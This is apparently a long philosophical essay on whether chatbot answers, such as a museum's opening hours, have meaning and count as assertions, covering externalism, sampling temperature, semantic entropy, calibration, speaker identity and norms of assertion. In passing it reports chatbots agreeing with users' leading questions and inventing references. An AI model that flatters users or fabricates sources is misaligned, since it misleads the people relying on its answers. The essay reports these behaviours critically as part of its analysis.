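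Asking again helps with only part of this. A visitor who asks in many new conversations can average out the effect of chance, much as a nurse can by taking several readings with an erratic thermometer. But he only gets a more exact estimate of the model's probabilities. If the training text contains little about this museum and the model is relying on other museums' hours, he won't learn when this one opens even from a thousand answers.

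It therefore matters a great deal whether anything would have corrected the answer if it had been wrong. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that language models inherit the traces of human testimony but not its standing. The history of a model's text supports its outputs only if corrections that depended on the facts have survived selection and training. If the museum keeps its web page up to date and a chatbot copies the hours from it, the answer depends on the museum's actual hours, through the staff who update the page. The visitor can learn from the answer even if the chatbot asserted nothing, and he is also relying on a claim the museum made. If the chatbot guesses, the actual hours have no influence on the answer. The visitor then has at best some reason to think that museums of this sort usually open on Mondays, and he could believe the truth by luck.

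A person who learns in this way has to do work that a hearer can usually leave to a speaker. The father should know that a thermometer reads too high after a hot drink, and a chatbot's user should know what distorts its answers. One known distortion is the chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, whereas the father's expectations don't affect the thermometer's reading. A visitor who asks "You're open on Mondays, aren't you?" may get a different answer from one who asks which days the museum is closed.

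## Whether chatbot sentences have a definite meaning

A visitor who learns a museum's opening hours from a chatbot has read its answer as an English sentence about that museum. If the answer has no meaning of its own, most of the other disputes about who asserted it don't arise, because it expresses no proposition for anyone to assert. Even a meaningful sentence can be spoken without being asserted, as when an actor delivers a line.

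"The museum is open on Mondays" has a meaning in English, but philosophers disagree about whether it has that meaning when a chatbot produces it. If waves happened to leave the same letters on a beach, the letters would mean nothing, even if a passer-by could read them. Explaining the difference between a sentence and marks that only look like one is a task for metasemantics, the theory of what gives words their meanings.

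### Meaning from outside the head

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to the person it was originally given to, rather than to whoever fits the description its user has in mind. Parents name a baby, and other people pick up the name from them and pass it on. Someone at the end of this chain still refers to that person, even if most of what she believes about him is false. For example, the only thing many people have heard about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind in fact discovered first. These people are still talking about Peano when they use his name, even though Dedekind fits their description.

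Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words such as "water". He imagined a planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there and on Earth could have had the same thoughts when they said "water", yet they would have been talking about different liquids. Putnam also couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on people who could.

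Tyler Burge described a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge concluded that the patient's belief had been about arthritis all along, because the patient left the meaning of the word to his community. Philosophers call this reliance on others deference. Externalism is the general view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

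### Whether a model can borrow its words

Externalism seems to support the view that chatbot sentences have a definite meaning. Putnam could talk about elms despite knowing little about trees, so a language model may be able to talk about museums without having seen one. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a man named Luke whose only information about Peano comes from an article's false claim that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he is still talking about Peano. They argue that a model's words may refer in the same way, because its training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use" rather than bare shapes.

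Ostertag (2025) objects in *Language Models and Externalism* that history alone can't make a word refer to anything. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because there has never been any XYZ around here, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because there was oxygen wherever people used the word for H₂O. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve this, since even chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment.

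This is a good objection to the claim that history is enough, but it applies just as much to people's words. Something made "water" refer to H₂O in English, and Mandelkern and Linzen could say that a model inherits that reference, whatever established it.

Ostertag's other objection concerns how speakers inherit a name's reference. Kripke thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention would have to be very slight, perhaps just an unspoken intention to be part of a linguistic community, and that they see no clear argument either way about whether models can have it. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had these intentions, or if inheriting reference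 didn't require them, but he doubts that either is true.

Cappelen and Dever think a model can borrow meanings without having intentions. Externalism, like theories of assertion, has depended on human psychology, and their 2021 book tries to free it from that dependence. They think looking for the meaning of a network's output in its weights, rather than in its environment and the society around it, is as pointless as examining a banknote's molecules to learn what makes it valuable. For names, they propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information in its training data. On this view, if the information that a model's training text associates with "Peano" comes mostly from Peano, the model's "Peano" refers to him, even if the model intends nothing.

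### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye share the externalist view of how names get their reference, yet conclude that everything a language model produces is meaningless. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions. Their paper is a chapter of *Communicating with AI* (2026), an Oxford collection edited by Cappelen and Rachel Sterken. The collection also includes Cappelen and Dever's "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs".

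Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to be saying that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners' interpretation made more sense. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if she is comparing him with people in general.

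Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous in English. Any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker's marks to the conventions of one of them. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. They require only an implicit intention, which Sita has if her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat". Requiring speakers to think about conventions would exclude children.

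The second premise is that language models lack even implicit intentions. Software splits text into tokens for efficiency, so a token needn't be a unit of meaning. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing inside it registers that its numbers stand for words rather than, say, "the brain activity of a fish". Training rewards only predicting the next token, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.

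They answer the appeal to deference in the same way. Luke borrowed the name "Peano" because reading the article gave him a concept of Peano, which he would keep separate from his concept of a pet with the same name. A model has no such concepts, they say, so it can't defer to anyone. They think Cappelen and Dever's proposal fails for a related reason. Peano can't be the source of a model's information about him if the model encodes nothing *as* information about him. They add that millions of people are called Muhammad. On the proposal, if a famous boxer is the dominant source of a model's representation of that name, the model refers to the boxer even when it is telling some other Muhammad his credit score.

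Some philosophers look for meaning inside the system instead. Baggio and Murphy take this internalist approach in *On the referential capacity of language models*, a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. On one internalist theory, a word's meaning is its role in reasoning. Someone means *and* by "and" if she is disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use this kind of theory to argue that some model outputs are meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages. They argue that the pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if A and B already stand for propositions, and they deny that A and B do.

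Chatbot answers seem meaningful, and people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, like Mallory, explain this by pretence. Readers give the text what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, as they might with an ant's trail that happened to look like writing. A reader who asks whether any mammals can fly takes "bat" in the answer to mean the animal, because he is more likely to learn something that way. Cappelen and Dever recommend a similar rule of interpretation, but they think it reveals what the output actually means.

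Lederman and Mahowald (2024) suggest that a model's text has a derived meaning, as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model responds only to statistical patterns, so training would have produced the same weights and outputs if people had written exactly the same texts in a language with English grammar but different meanings. An externalist can accept this and still hold that the text has a derived meaning. In Putnam's thought experiment, two populations have the same things in their heads but mean different liquids by "water". By the same reasoning, two identical models could produce sentences with different meanings if the people who wrote their training texts spoke different languages.

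### Slips of the tongue

Part of the case for the second premise is out of date, or at least too simple. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. That's true only of the first step of processing. Stone and Stojnić explain that a modern model then recomputes each token's vector using the tokens around it. Training pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction near words such as "serve" and "fault", and in another near words such as "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić cite studies which found that models do separate the senses of words in this way. A model can therefore represent the boxer and the loan applicant differently. This weakens the Muhammad objection, but it doesn't show that a model that can tell two senses apart intends one of them.

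Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions. In their June 2026 paper, they instead attack the first premise, arguing that people's words don't get their meanings from intentions either. Suppose a trivia contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false and loses the point, even if everyone can tell it was a slip. The word "rats" meant rats even though she didn't intend to say it. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who then tests a patient at four. It would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message had no meaning.

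On their view, an utterance contains the word "rats" if the speaker's language system selected that word from its store. It is the same word other people use if it traces back through them to the same coining. The aardvark's name is a new word with the same spelling as the emperor's. A model also selects items it acquired from people's uses of them, so its words are English words with their ordinary meanings.

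This account gives the same verdict on Sita as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's does, because she selected the word for the animal, so her case doesn't show that intention matters rather than selection. The quiz contestant's case does separate the two, and it supports Stone and Stojnić. The best reply is probably that the contestant intended to speak English, and that this general intention gives even her slips a meaning. A chatbot might lack that intention too. Stone and Stojnić compare chatbots to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves because its designers built it to conform to the rules, whether or not it intends to follow them. One can also answer that a museum with a chatbot intends the text on its English website to be English.

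An intention of that kind doesn't settle every ambiguity, though. Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules also settle many of them. People find "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" odd because the parallel between the clauses makes "her" refer to Reagan, even if the speaker obviously meant Thatcher.

The rules of a language sometimes leave two readings of a sentence open. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence is listing what people did to Stanley. If a chatbot produced this sentence, something about the chatbot or the conversation would have to determine who "him" refers to, and it isn't obvious that anything would. So chatbot sentences could be meaningful in general even if some have no definite meaning.

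The sentence about Mondays is an easier case. The only real uncertainty is which museum it is about, and the visitor's question normally settles that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves seem to allow that a context-sensitive word in a chatbot's answer might take its meaning from the user's prompt.

### Training history or present use

A related debate concerns what, if anything, a model's internal states represent. It bears on the second premise because Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from internal representations to behaviour. If some state inside a model represents that the museum is open on Mondays, and that state leads the model to output "The museum is open on Mondays", then the model has something close to the implicit intention they say it lacks.

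Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain representation by etiological function, the kind of function that Kelp and Simion attribute to assertion. For example, activity in a frog's brain represents flies if activity of that kind helped the frog's ancestors survive by carrying information about flies. Several philosophers apply this to AI by treating training as the counterpart of natural selection. On their view, if training selected a state because it carried information about something, the state represents that thing.

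*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that present purposes matter more than history. An AI system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something, and each part has the function of doing whatever it contributes to that, even if nobody knows how the part works. For example, ancient Roman concrete resists seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that are hard to fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but the minerals still had the function of forming them because the plates served the builders' purpose. The abstract adds that researchers who study a model's internal states usually want to explain how well it does its current job, regardless of what its training selected for.

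The two approaches can give different results for the museum's chatbot. Suppose that training selected a state only for tracking which words tend to follow "The museum is". When the chatbot wrongly outputs "open", that state may have performed its function perfectly, because most such sentences do continue that way. On the deployment view, the state has misrepresented the museum, because the museum uses the chatbot to tell people its hours. The deployment view fits better with the ordinary judgment that something went wrong.

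However, the deployment view seems to make a state's content depend on the user. If a novelist runs the same model to write about an imaginary museum, the same state may no longer be about real opening hours. The training-history view avoids this dependence, and it might also count the guess as an error if developers fine-tuned the model to give correct answers.

### A real name and an invented one

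Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. If a chatbot outputs Luke's sentence, that Peano proved it, most of the externalists discussed here would say the chatbot has produced a falsehood about Peano, and Stone and Stojnić would agree. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the sentence is neither true nor false, though a user who takes it at face value will end up with a false belief about Peano.

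Invented names are a harder case. Chatbots often make up references, which Stone and Stojnić note has caused trouble in court cases and government reports. Suppose a chatbot says "Ilse Varnholt showed in *The Monday Museum* that closing on Mondays saves money", but neither the historian nor the book exists. "Ilse" has a long history as a first name, but no chain of earlier uses connects the full name here to a person. Even if somebody called Ilse Varnholt turned up, the chatbot's use of the name wouldn't refer to her. Kripke similarly said that a real detective who happened to do everything in the Sherlock Holmes stories wouldn't be Holmes for that reason alone.

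What the sentence means then depends on one's theory of names. If a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition, the proposition is incomplete because Varnholt never existed. Some philosophers conclude that such a sentence is neither true nor false, while others count it as false. If a name is short for a description, as Bertrand Russell held, the sentence means that there was such a historian, so it is false. People's words raise the same problem. Nineteenth-century astronomers used the name "Vulcan" for a planet between Mercury and the Sun that turned out not to exist, and nobody thinks their sentences were gibberish. An empty name is therefore no special reason to think that chatbots' words are meaningless.

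The user can make his complaint without a theory of names. The chatbot's answer implies that a book called *The Monday Museum* exists and that someone named Ilse Varnholt wrote it. If the chatbot's words mean anything, that claim is false. If the chatbot had credited the book to Kripke, it would have produced a false sentence about Kripke.

An invented name can also refer to a real person. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure and describe him. It produced "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, and that it can do so only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić reply that if a friend wrote much the same text while trying to describe Paul Barras, another revolutionary, it would still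 be about Robespierre. On their view, what a new name refers to depends on the circumstances that prompted it and how the text introduces it.

The same could be true of some made-up references. If the chatbot produced the sentence about Varnholt by garbling training text about a real historian with a different name, "Ilse Varnholt" might refer to that historian, and what the chatbot said about her research might even be true. The user would see the same words if the chatbot had invented her entirely.

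## Which of many possible answers is the claim

A chatbot that tells one visitor "The museum is open on Mondays" might tell the next visitor the opposite, even if its words have their ordinary meaning. In the earlier example, the model gives "open" a probability of 0.7 and "closed" 0.3, and the software picks between them at random. The chatbot might be claiming that the museum is open, claiming different things to different people, or claiming something more like "It's probably open".

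### Temperature

The software can adjust the model's probabilities before it picks a token. The model computes a score *z*<sub>i</sub> for each possible next token *i*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, *T*:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are. Any other temperature *T* in effect raises them to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09 when squared, then about 0.84 and 0.16 when divided by their sum, 0.58.

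Two visitors get conflicting answers if one sees "open" and the other sees "closed", in either order. At temperature 1, the chance of this is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

| Temperature | "Open" | "Closed" | Chance that two visitors get conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

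At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score. Whoever configures the chatbot can therefore make its answers agree without giving it better information. If the museum is closed on Mondays, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raises the share of misinformed visitors from 70 percent to almost 100 percent.

Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee a single answer in practice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines gave a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

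The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0 rather than 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions. So the words one person sees can depend on how many other people are using the service. When the researchers kept the order of the additions the same, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

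Rounding is very unlikely to reverse a preference as clear as 0.7 against 0.3. But a long answer contains many choices between almost equally likely tokens, and one different token can change everything after it.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Different words don't always make a different claim. "The museum is open on Mondays" and "Yes, you can visit on a Monday" give the visitor the same information. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning rather than in wording. They sample several answers to a question, usually ten, and have another model check whether each answer implies the other. If two answers imply each other, they go in the same group. The semantic entropy of the question *x* is then

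SE(*x*) = −Σ<sub>c</sub> *P*(*c* | *x*) ln *P*(*c* | *x*)

where *P*(*c* | *x*) is the total probability of all the wordings in group *c*. For the museum at temperature 1, this is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero if every answer meant the same thing, and about 0.69 if "open" and "closed" were equally likely.

The result depends on how finely one divides meanings. Being born in Queens implies being born in New York City, but not the reverse, so the Feynman answers would fall into two groups even though they don't conflict. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem when their method separated answers that gave a launch date as "1998" from those that gave "1 October 1998".

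The method is meant to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could have produced a different answer. One of the tested models sometimes named the correct target of a cancer drug and sometimes a similar but wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen correct answer had a 79 percent chance of scoring as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one. The figure was 69 percent for a measure that ignored meaning, and it would be 50 percent for guessing.

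An answer with low entropy can still be false. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives at temperature zero and repeats, with the same meaning, in 15 random samples. The museum's chatbot would probably make this kind of error if it were copying an outdated web page. According to *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), high entropy signals uncertainty but doesn't show whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or has failed in some other way. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adds that small changes to a model can shift the probabilities a lot, so semantic entropy isn't reliable by itself.

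A more basic question is whether these probabilities carry any information about the museum. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 percent of the time when its confidence is 70 percent. They found that models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Their explanation is that an overconfident model could reduce its training error by making its most probable answers slightly less probable, and pretraining usually makes such easy improvements.

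This calibration did not hold in models fine-tuned to follow instructions or in models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Fine-tuning made models 3.7 percent more accurate on average but added 13.1 percent to a standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Formatting the text as a chat added another 2.7 percent. So if 70 percent of a chatbot's answers are "open," that is weak evidence that there is a 70 percent chance the museum is open.

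### Candidates for the claim

The view that a chatbot claims its most probable answer, and that visitors who see "closed" are just seeing noise, has two problems. Farquhar and colleagues take a similar approach when they sample one answer at a temperature of 0.1, treat it as the model's "best generation", and grade the model on it. First, the most probable sentence may not have the most probable meaning. Suppose the model has three ways of saying the museum is open, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, and one way of saying it is closed, with a probability of 0.3. The most probable sentence says the museum is closed, although 70 percent of the answers say it is open. Counting meanings instead of sentences avoids this problem, but the view still implies that a visitor who read only "closed" received the claim that the museum is open.

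Another candidate is the answer that stays the same however the visitor words the question. This seems to test what the chatbot believes more than what it claims. If a leading question can change the answer from "closed" to "open", then on this proposal the chatbot has claimed nothing about Mondays, whatever the visitor read. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that a model has no stable belief about it. That may well be right, but people often assert things without a settled belief about them, as when a student bluffs in an oral exam.

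If the claim is the whole distribution, the chatbot told both visitors that there was a 70 percent chance the museum was open, but neither visitor saw a probability. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70 percent likely but says only "It will rain tomorrow" has claimed that it will rain. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) suggests another way to read the distribution, in which someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next. This is a fair description of what the model computes, but the visitors wanted to know whether the museum was open. On this reading, "open" could be a good answer even if the museum was closed, because it may be the most likely next word.

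The remaining options are that the chatbot claims each answer it displays, or that it claims nothing. Randomness alone is a poor reason to say that it claims nothing. A clerk who secretly tosses a coin to decide what to say still makes a claim, just like one who guesses, so an answer can be a claim even if a random number could have reversed it. Anyone who thinks chatbots assert nothing needs one of the arguments about intentions, understanding or personhood.

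People's answers also vary from day to day. A clerk who says "open" on Tuesday might have said "closed" on Wednesday after a bad night's sleep, but that doesn't change what she said on Tuesday. If we could wipe her memory and ask her a hundred times, she might say "closed" thirty times. We would then trust her less, but we wouldn't conclude that she had claimed something else on Tuesday. So if chatbots make claims at all, the displayed answer is the best candidate for the claim. The other answers they might have given are evidence of how far to trust the claim and whether there is a belief behind it.

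### Regenerated, discarded and edited answers

Many chatbots have a button that produces a new answer to the same question. Suppose a visitor asks whether a museum is open, sees "open", presses the button and sees "closed". The software typically leaves the old answer out of the text it sends to the model, so the new answer isn't a correction of the old one. If each displayed answer is a claim, the visitor has received two conflicting claims and no retraction. On the other proposals, the chatbot's claim stays the same, because the question and the probabilities haven't changed. But if the visitor had already told his sister that the museum was open, he was passing on the answer he had seen.

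Some systems generate several answers and display only one. The discarded drafts aren't claims, just as a sentence deleted from an email before it's sent isn't a claim. Drafts are a bigger problem for the proposals based on probability, because choosing among drafts changes the probabilities. If the model answers "open" 70 percent of the time, a system that samples three answers and displays the majority answer will show "open" 78 percent of the time, and the system's distribution is the one that matters to visitors.

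Many recent systems also write a reasoning trace, text in which they work towards an answer. A trace might include "The museum is open on Mondays. But wait, many museums close then." Some services show users the trace or a summary of it. A person who thinks aloud isn't claiming everything she says along the way, so a sentence on the screen is a claim only if the system presents it as an answer.

Reasoning traces also make it unclear which distribution would be the claim. Suppose that 72 percent of the traces lead the model to answer "open" with a probability of 0.95, and the other 28 percent lead it to answer "closed" with the same probability. Before the trace, "open" has a probability of about 0.7, but afterward the model is nearly certain of one answer or the other. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation that reasoning upsets calibration because the model can't easily predict beforehand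 where its reasoning will lead. The most probable answer can change during the trace for the same reason. An answer that stays the same across rewordings would also have to stay the same across traces.

Finally, some interfaces let users edit the chatbot's earlier replies. If a visitor changes "open" to "closed", the screen shows "closed" as the chatbot's answer, but the visitor has forged it. A displayed answer therefore counts as the chatbot's only if the system produced it. The model may not be able to detect the edit, however. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that a model rereading a transcript of its own answers runs essentially the same computations as when it wrote them, except that it reads the tokens instead of sampling them. The model will therefore tend to continue as if "closed" had been its own answer. The edit doesn't change how probable "open" was,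 but it changes the probabilities of everything that follows. If the chatbot then explains why the museum closes on Mondays, that explanation is its own output, and the chatbot may have claimed that the museum is closed on Mondays.

### Who is speaking across conversations

If one visitor is told "open" and another is told "closed", it matters whether the same speaker answered both, because one clerk would have contradicted herself, while two clerks would only have disagreed.

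In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers considers what a user is talking to. Beckmann and Butlin describe his reasons for rejecting the two most obvious answers. The first is the model itself, the function its weights define, which is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different conversations. The second is the hardware, but a server in New York may process one message and a server in Texas the next, and each server handles many conversations at once.

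A better candidate for the speaker is a *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. But some services switch between models partway through a conversation. Chalmers therefore favours the *thread*, a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. On this view, the two visitors talked to different speakers, and neither speaker contradicted itself. It is less clear whether a regenerated answer comes from the same speaker, since it starts a second branch from the same conversation.

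Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model brings in a new mind. They describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". An internal state representing "rabbit" was active before the model began the line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. If another model took over halfway through the line, it would receive the words written so far but not that internal state, and it might end the line with "habit" instead. Jonathan Birch argues that even without a change of model, too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for there to be a lasting speaker. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks internal states like the one for "rabbit", which a model carries forward from earlier tokens.

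The speaker might also be a persona, a character with fairly stable values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train their models to play. Beckmann and Butlin report a small experiment on a conversation in which a model had gradually begun to describe itself as conscious. They asked it ten times who it was, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they altered the internal states stored from its earlier replies, it called itself a "language model" every time. They also cite Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that whether a model internally marks a claim as true or false depends on the persona it has adopted.

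On one version of the persona view, the speaker is the part of a single conversation in which a persona is active, so the two visitors still talked to different speakers. On another, the speaker is the set of mechanisms that produce the persona wherever it appears, so both visitors talked to the same assistant, and it contradicted itself. Beckmann and Butlin take both versions and the virtual instance view seriously, and don't choose among the three. *The Artificial Self* similarly argues that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundaries of an AI's identity.

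These proposals are mainly about where to find minds or conversation partners, and they make no difference if the museum is the speaker. If the museum has authorised its chatbot to answer questions about visiting, the museum has told one visitor that it is open on Mondays and another that it is closed on Mondays, just as if two of its clerks had given those answers.

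## Truth, belief and knowledge as standards for chatbot statements

A museum that gives two visitors opposite answers about Mondays has told one of them something false. That is a fault in the answer, but the speaker isn't always equally to blame. A clerk who misinforms a visitor because the printed schedule is wrong seems to have done better than one who makes the hours up. Philosophers who think that assertion has a defining rule disagree about which of these clerks breaks it. They have four main proposals:

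- Truth norm: assert something only if it is true.
- Belief norm: assert something only if you believe it.
- Justification norm: assert something only if you have good enough grounds for it.
- Knowledge norm: assert something only if you know it.

### The arguments for each norm

The truth norm explains why a speaker who turns out to be wrong has to take her claim back, however careful she was. Defenders of the norm say that such a speaker, if she was careful, has broken the rule but has a good excuse. The norm also allows predictions. A fan who says her team will win has nothing to take back if it does, although she could hardly have known it would.

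G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", even though both halves could be true. The truth norm seems to permit this sentence whenever it is raining and the speaker hasn't realised. The belief norm rules it out, because the speaker may assert the first half only if she believes it, in which case the second half is false. The knowledge norm rules it out too, because knowing something requires believing it.

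The best-known argument for the knowledge norm concerns lotteries. Suppose Ann has one of a million tickets. After the draw, but before either of them has heard the result, a friend tells her "Your ticket didn't win." He is almost certainly right and has an excellent reason to believe what he says, but Ann could fairly object that he doesn't know it. Williamson concludes that a high probability isn't enough for assertion. His opponents can reply that the friend's mistake was to suggest that he had heard the result.

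Jennifer Lackey argues that a speaker needn't believe what she asserts. In her example, a teacher is a creationist for religious reasons but tells her pupils that humans evolved, because she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it. She seems to be doing her job well. As *Assertion and Belief* states Lackey's rule, a speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for her to believe it and she asserts it at least partly for that reason. One could object that the teacher is speaking for the school, as a spokesperson would.

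The table shows how three of the norms apply to "The museum is open on Mondays". It leaves out the belief norm because that norm depends on what is going on inside the model.

| Source of the answer | Museum's actual hours | Truth norm | Justification norm | Knowledge norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum's current page | Open | Met | Met | Met, if a chatbot can know things |
| Museum's outdated page | Closed | Broken | Arguably met | Broken |
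| Guess from other museums | Open | Met | Doubtful | Broken |
| Guess from other museums | Closed | Broken | Doubtful | Broken |

Even if 95 percent of similar museums open on Mondays, a guessed answer has no connection to this museum's hours, just as the friend's remark had no connection to the lottery draw.

The results change if the museum is the one making the claim. Its staff know that it is closed on Mondays, so the outdated page is no excuse, and the museum has arguably broken all four norms.

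### Being assessable by a norm and being bound by it

A parrot that says "It's Tuesday" on a Tuesday has produced a true sentence. We can assess its utterance by the truth norm, but the parrot would have done nothing wrong by saying the same thing on Wednesday. A speaker is bound by a norm only if she would be at fault for breaking it, and Williamson's theory is about speakers who are bound in this way. Filling in the table therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot asserted anything, because the truth or falsity of an answer doesn't determine whether it is an assertion.

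A standard for a product can bind the people responsible for it. Food-safety rules, for example, limit what sausages may contain, and butchers have to obey them. Similarly, a rule that chatbots should state only what they have good evidence for might bind developers and deployers, even if chatbots can't be bound by any rule. The belief norm is harder to apply this way, because a chatbot's answers can't be tested against its beliefs unless it has beliefs.

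### Evidence of belief-like states

*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a quick argument that models have beliefs. They can tell us the capital of France, so we naturally say that they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. But the paper points out that beliefs have a special standard of correctness: truth. A state that only predicts what people tend to write would still be working perfectly when it predicted a popular mistake, so it wouldn't be a belief by that standard.

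*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a simple behavioural test from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. A model passes if it consistently outputs a claim, or something similar, when someone asks it directly. A chatbot that answers "open" 70 percent of the time fails. The test seems too easy, because the chatbot would pass if the museum lowered the chatbot's sampling temperature to almost zero, even though it would have learned nothing about the museum.

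Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the model. With people, one can offer bets or pay for accurate forecasts, but a model can't collect the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read a model's internal activity directly. They train a probe, a separate program that tries to work out from this activity alone whether the model is processing a true or a false sentence. The probe might pick up on something that merely tends to go along with truth, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling what it finds belief-like:

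- Accuracy: it usually gets things right.
- Coherence: it doesn't mark both a claim and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the objection that models can't have beliefs because training only rewards them for predicting text. They say that evolution selected our ancestors only for reproducing, yet humans still came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce.

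Intervention studies are the best evidence that models use their internal representations of truth. Marks and Tegmark altered the internal activity of two models and so changed which statements the models treated as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) cites similar work by Li and colleagues (2023), who made models more truthful.

Sturgeon and colleagues studied what happens when a model plays a character with outdated beliefs, such as a Darwin who would accept that light travels through an invisible "aether". They put the probe's readings on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Fine-tuning a large Llama model on 300 replies in character made it play its characters very convincingly, but raised the readings for the characters' mistaken beliefs by only 0.05. When someone challenged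 these claims, the model defended them just 14 percent of the time.

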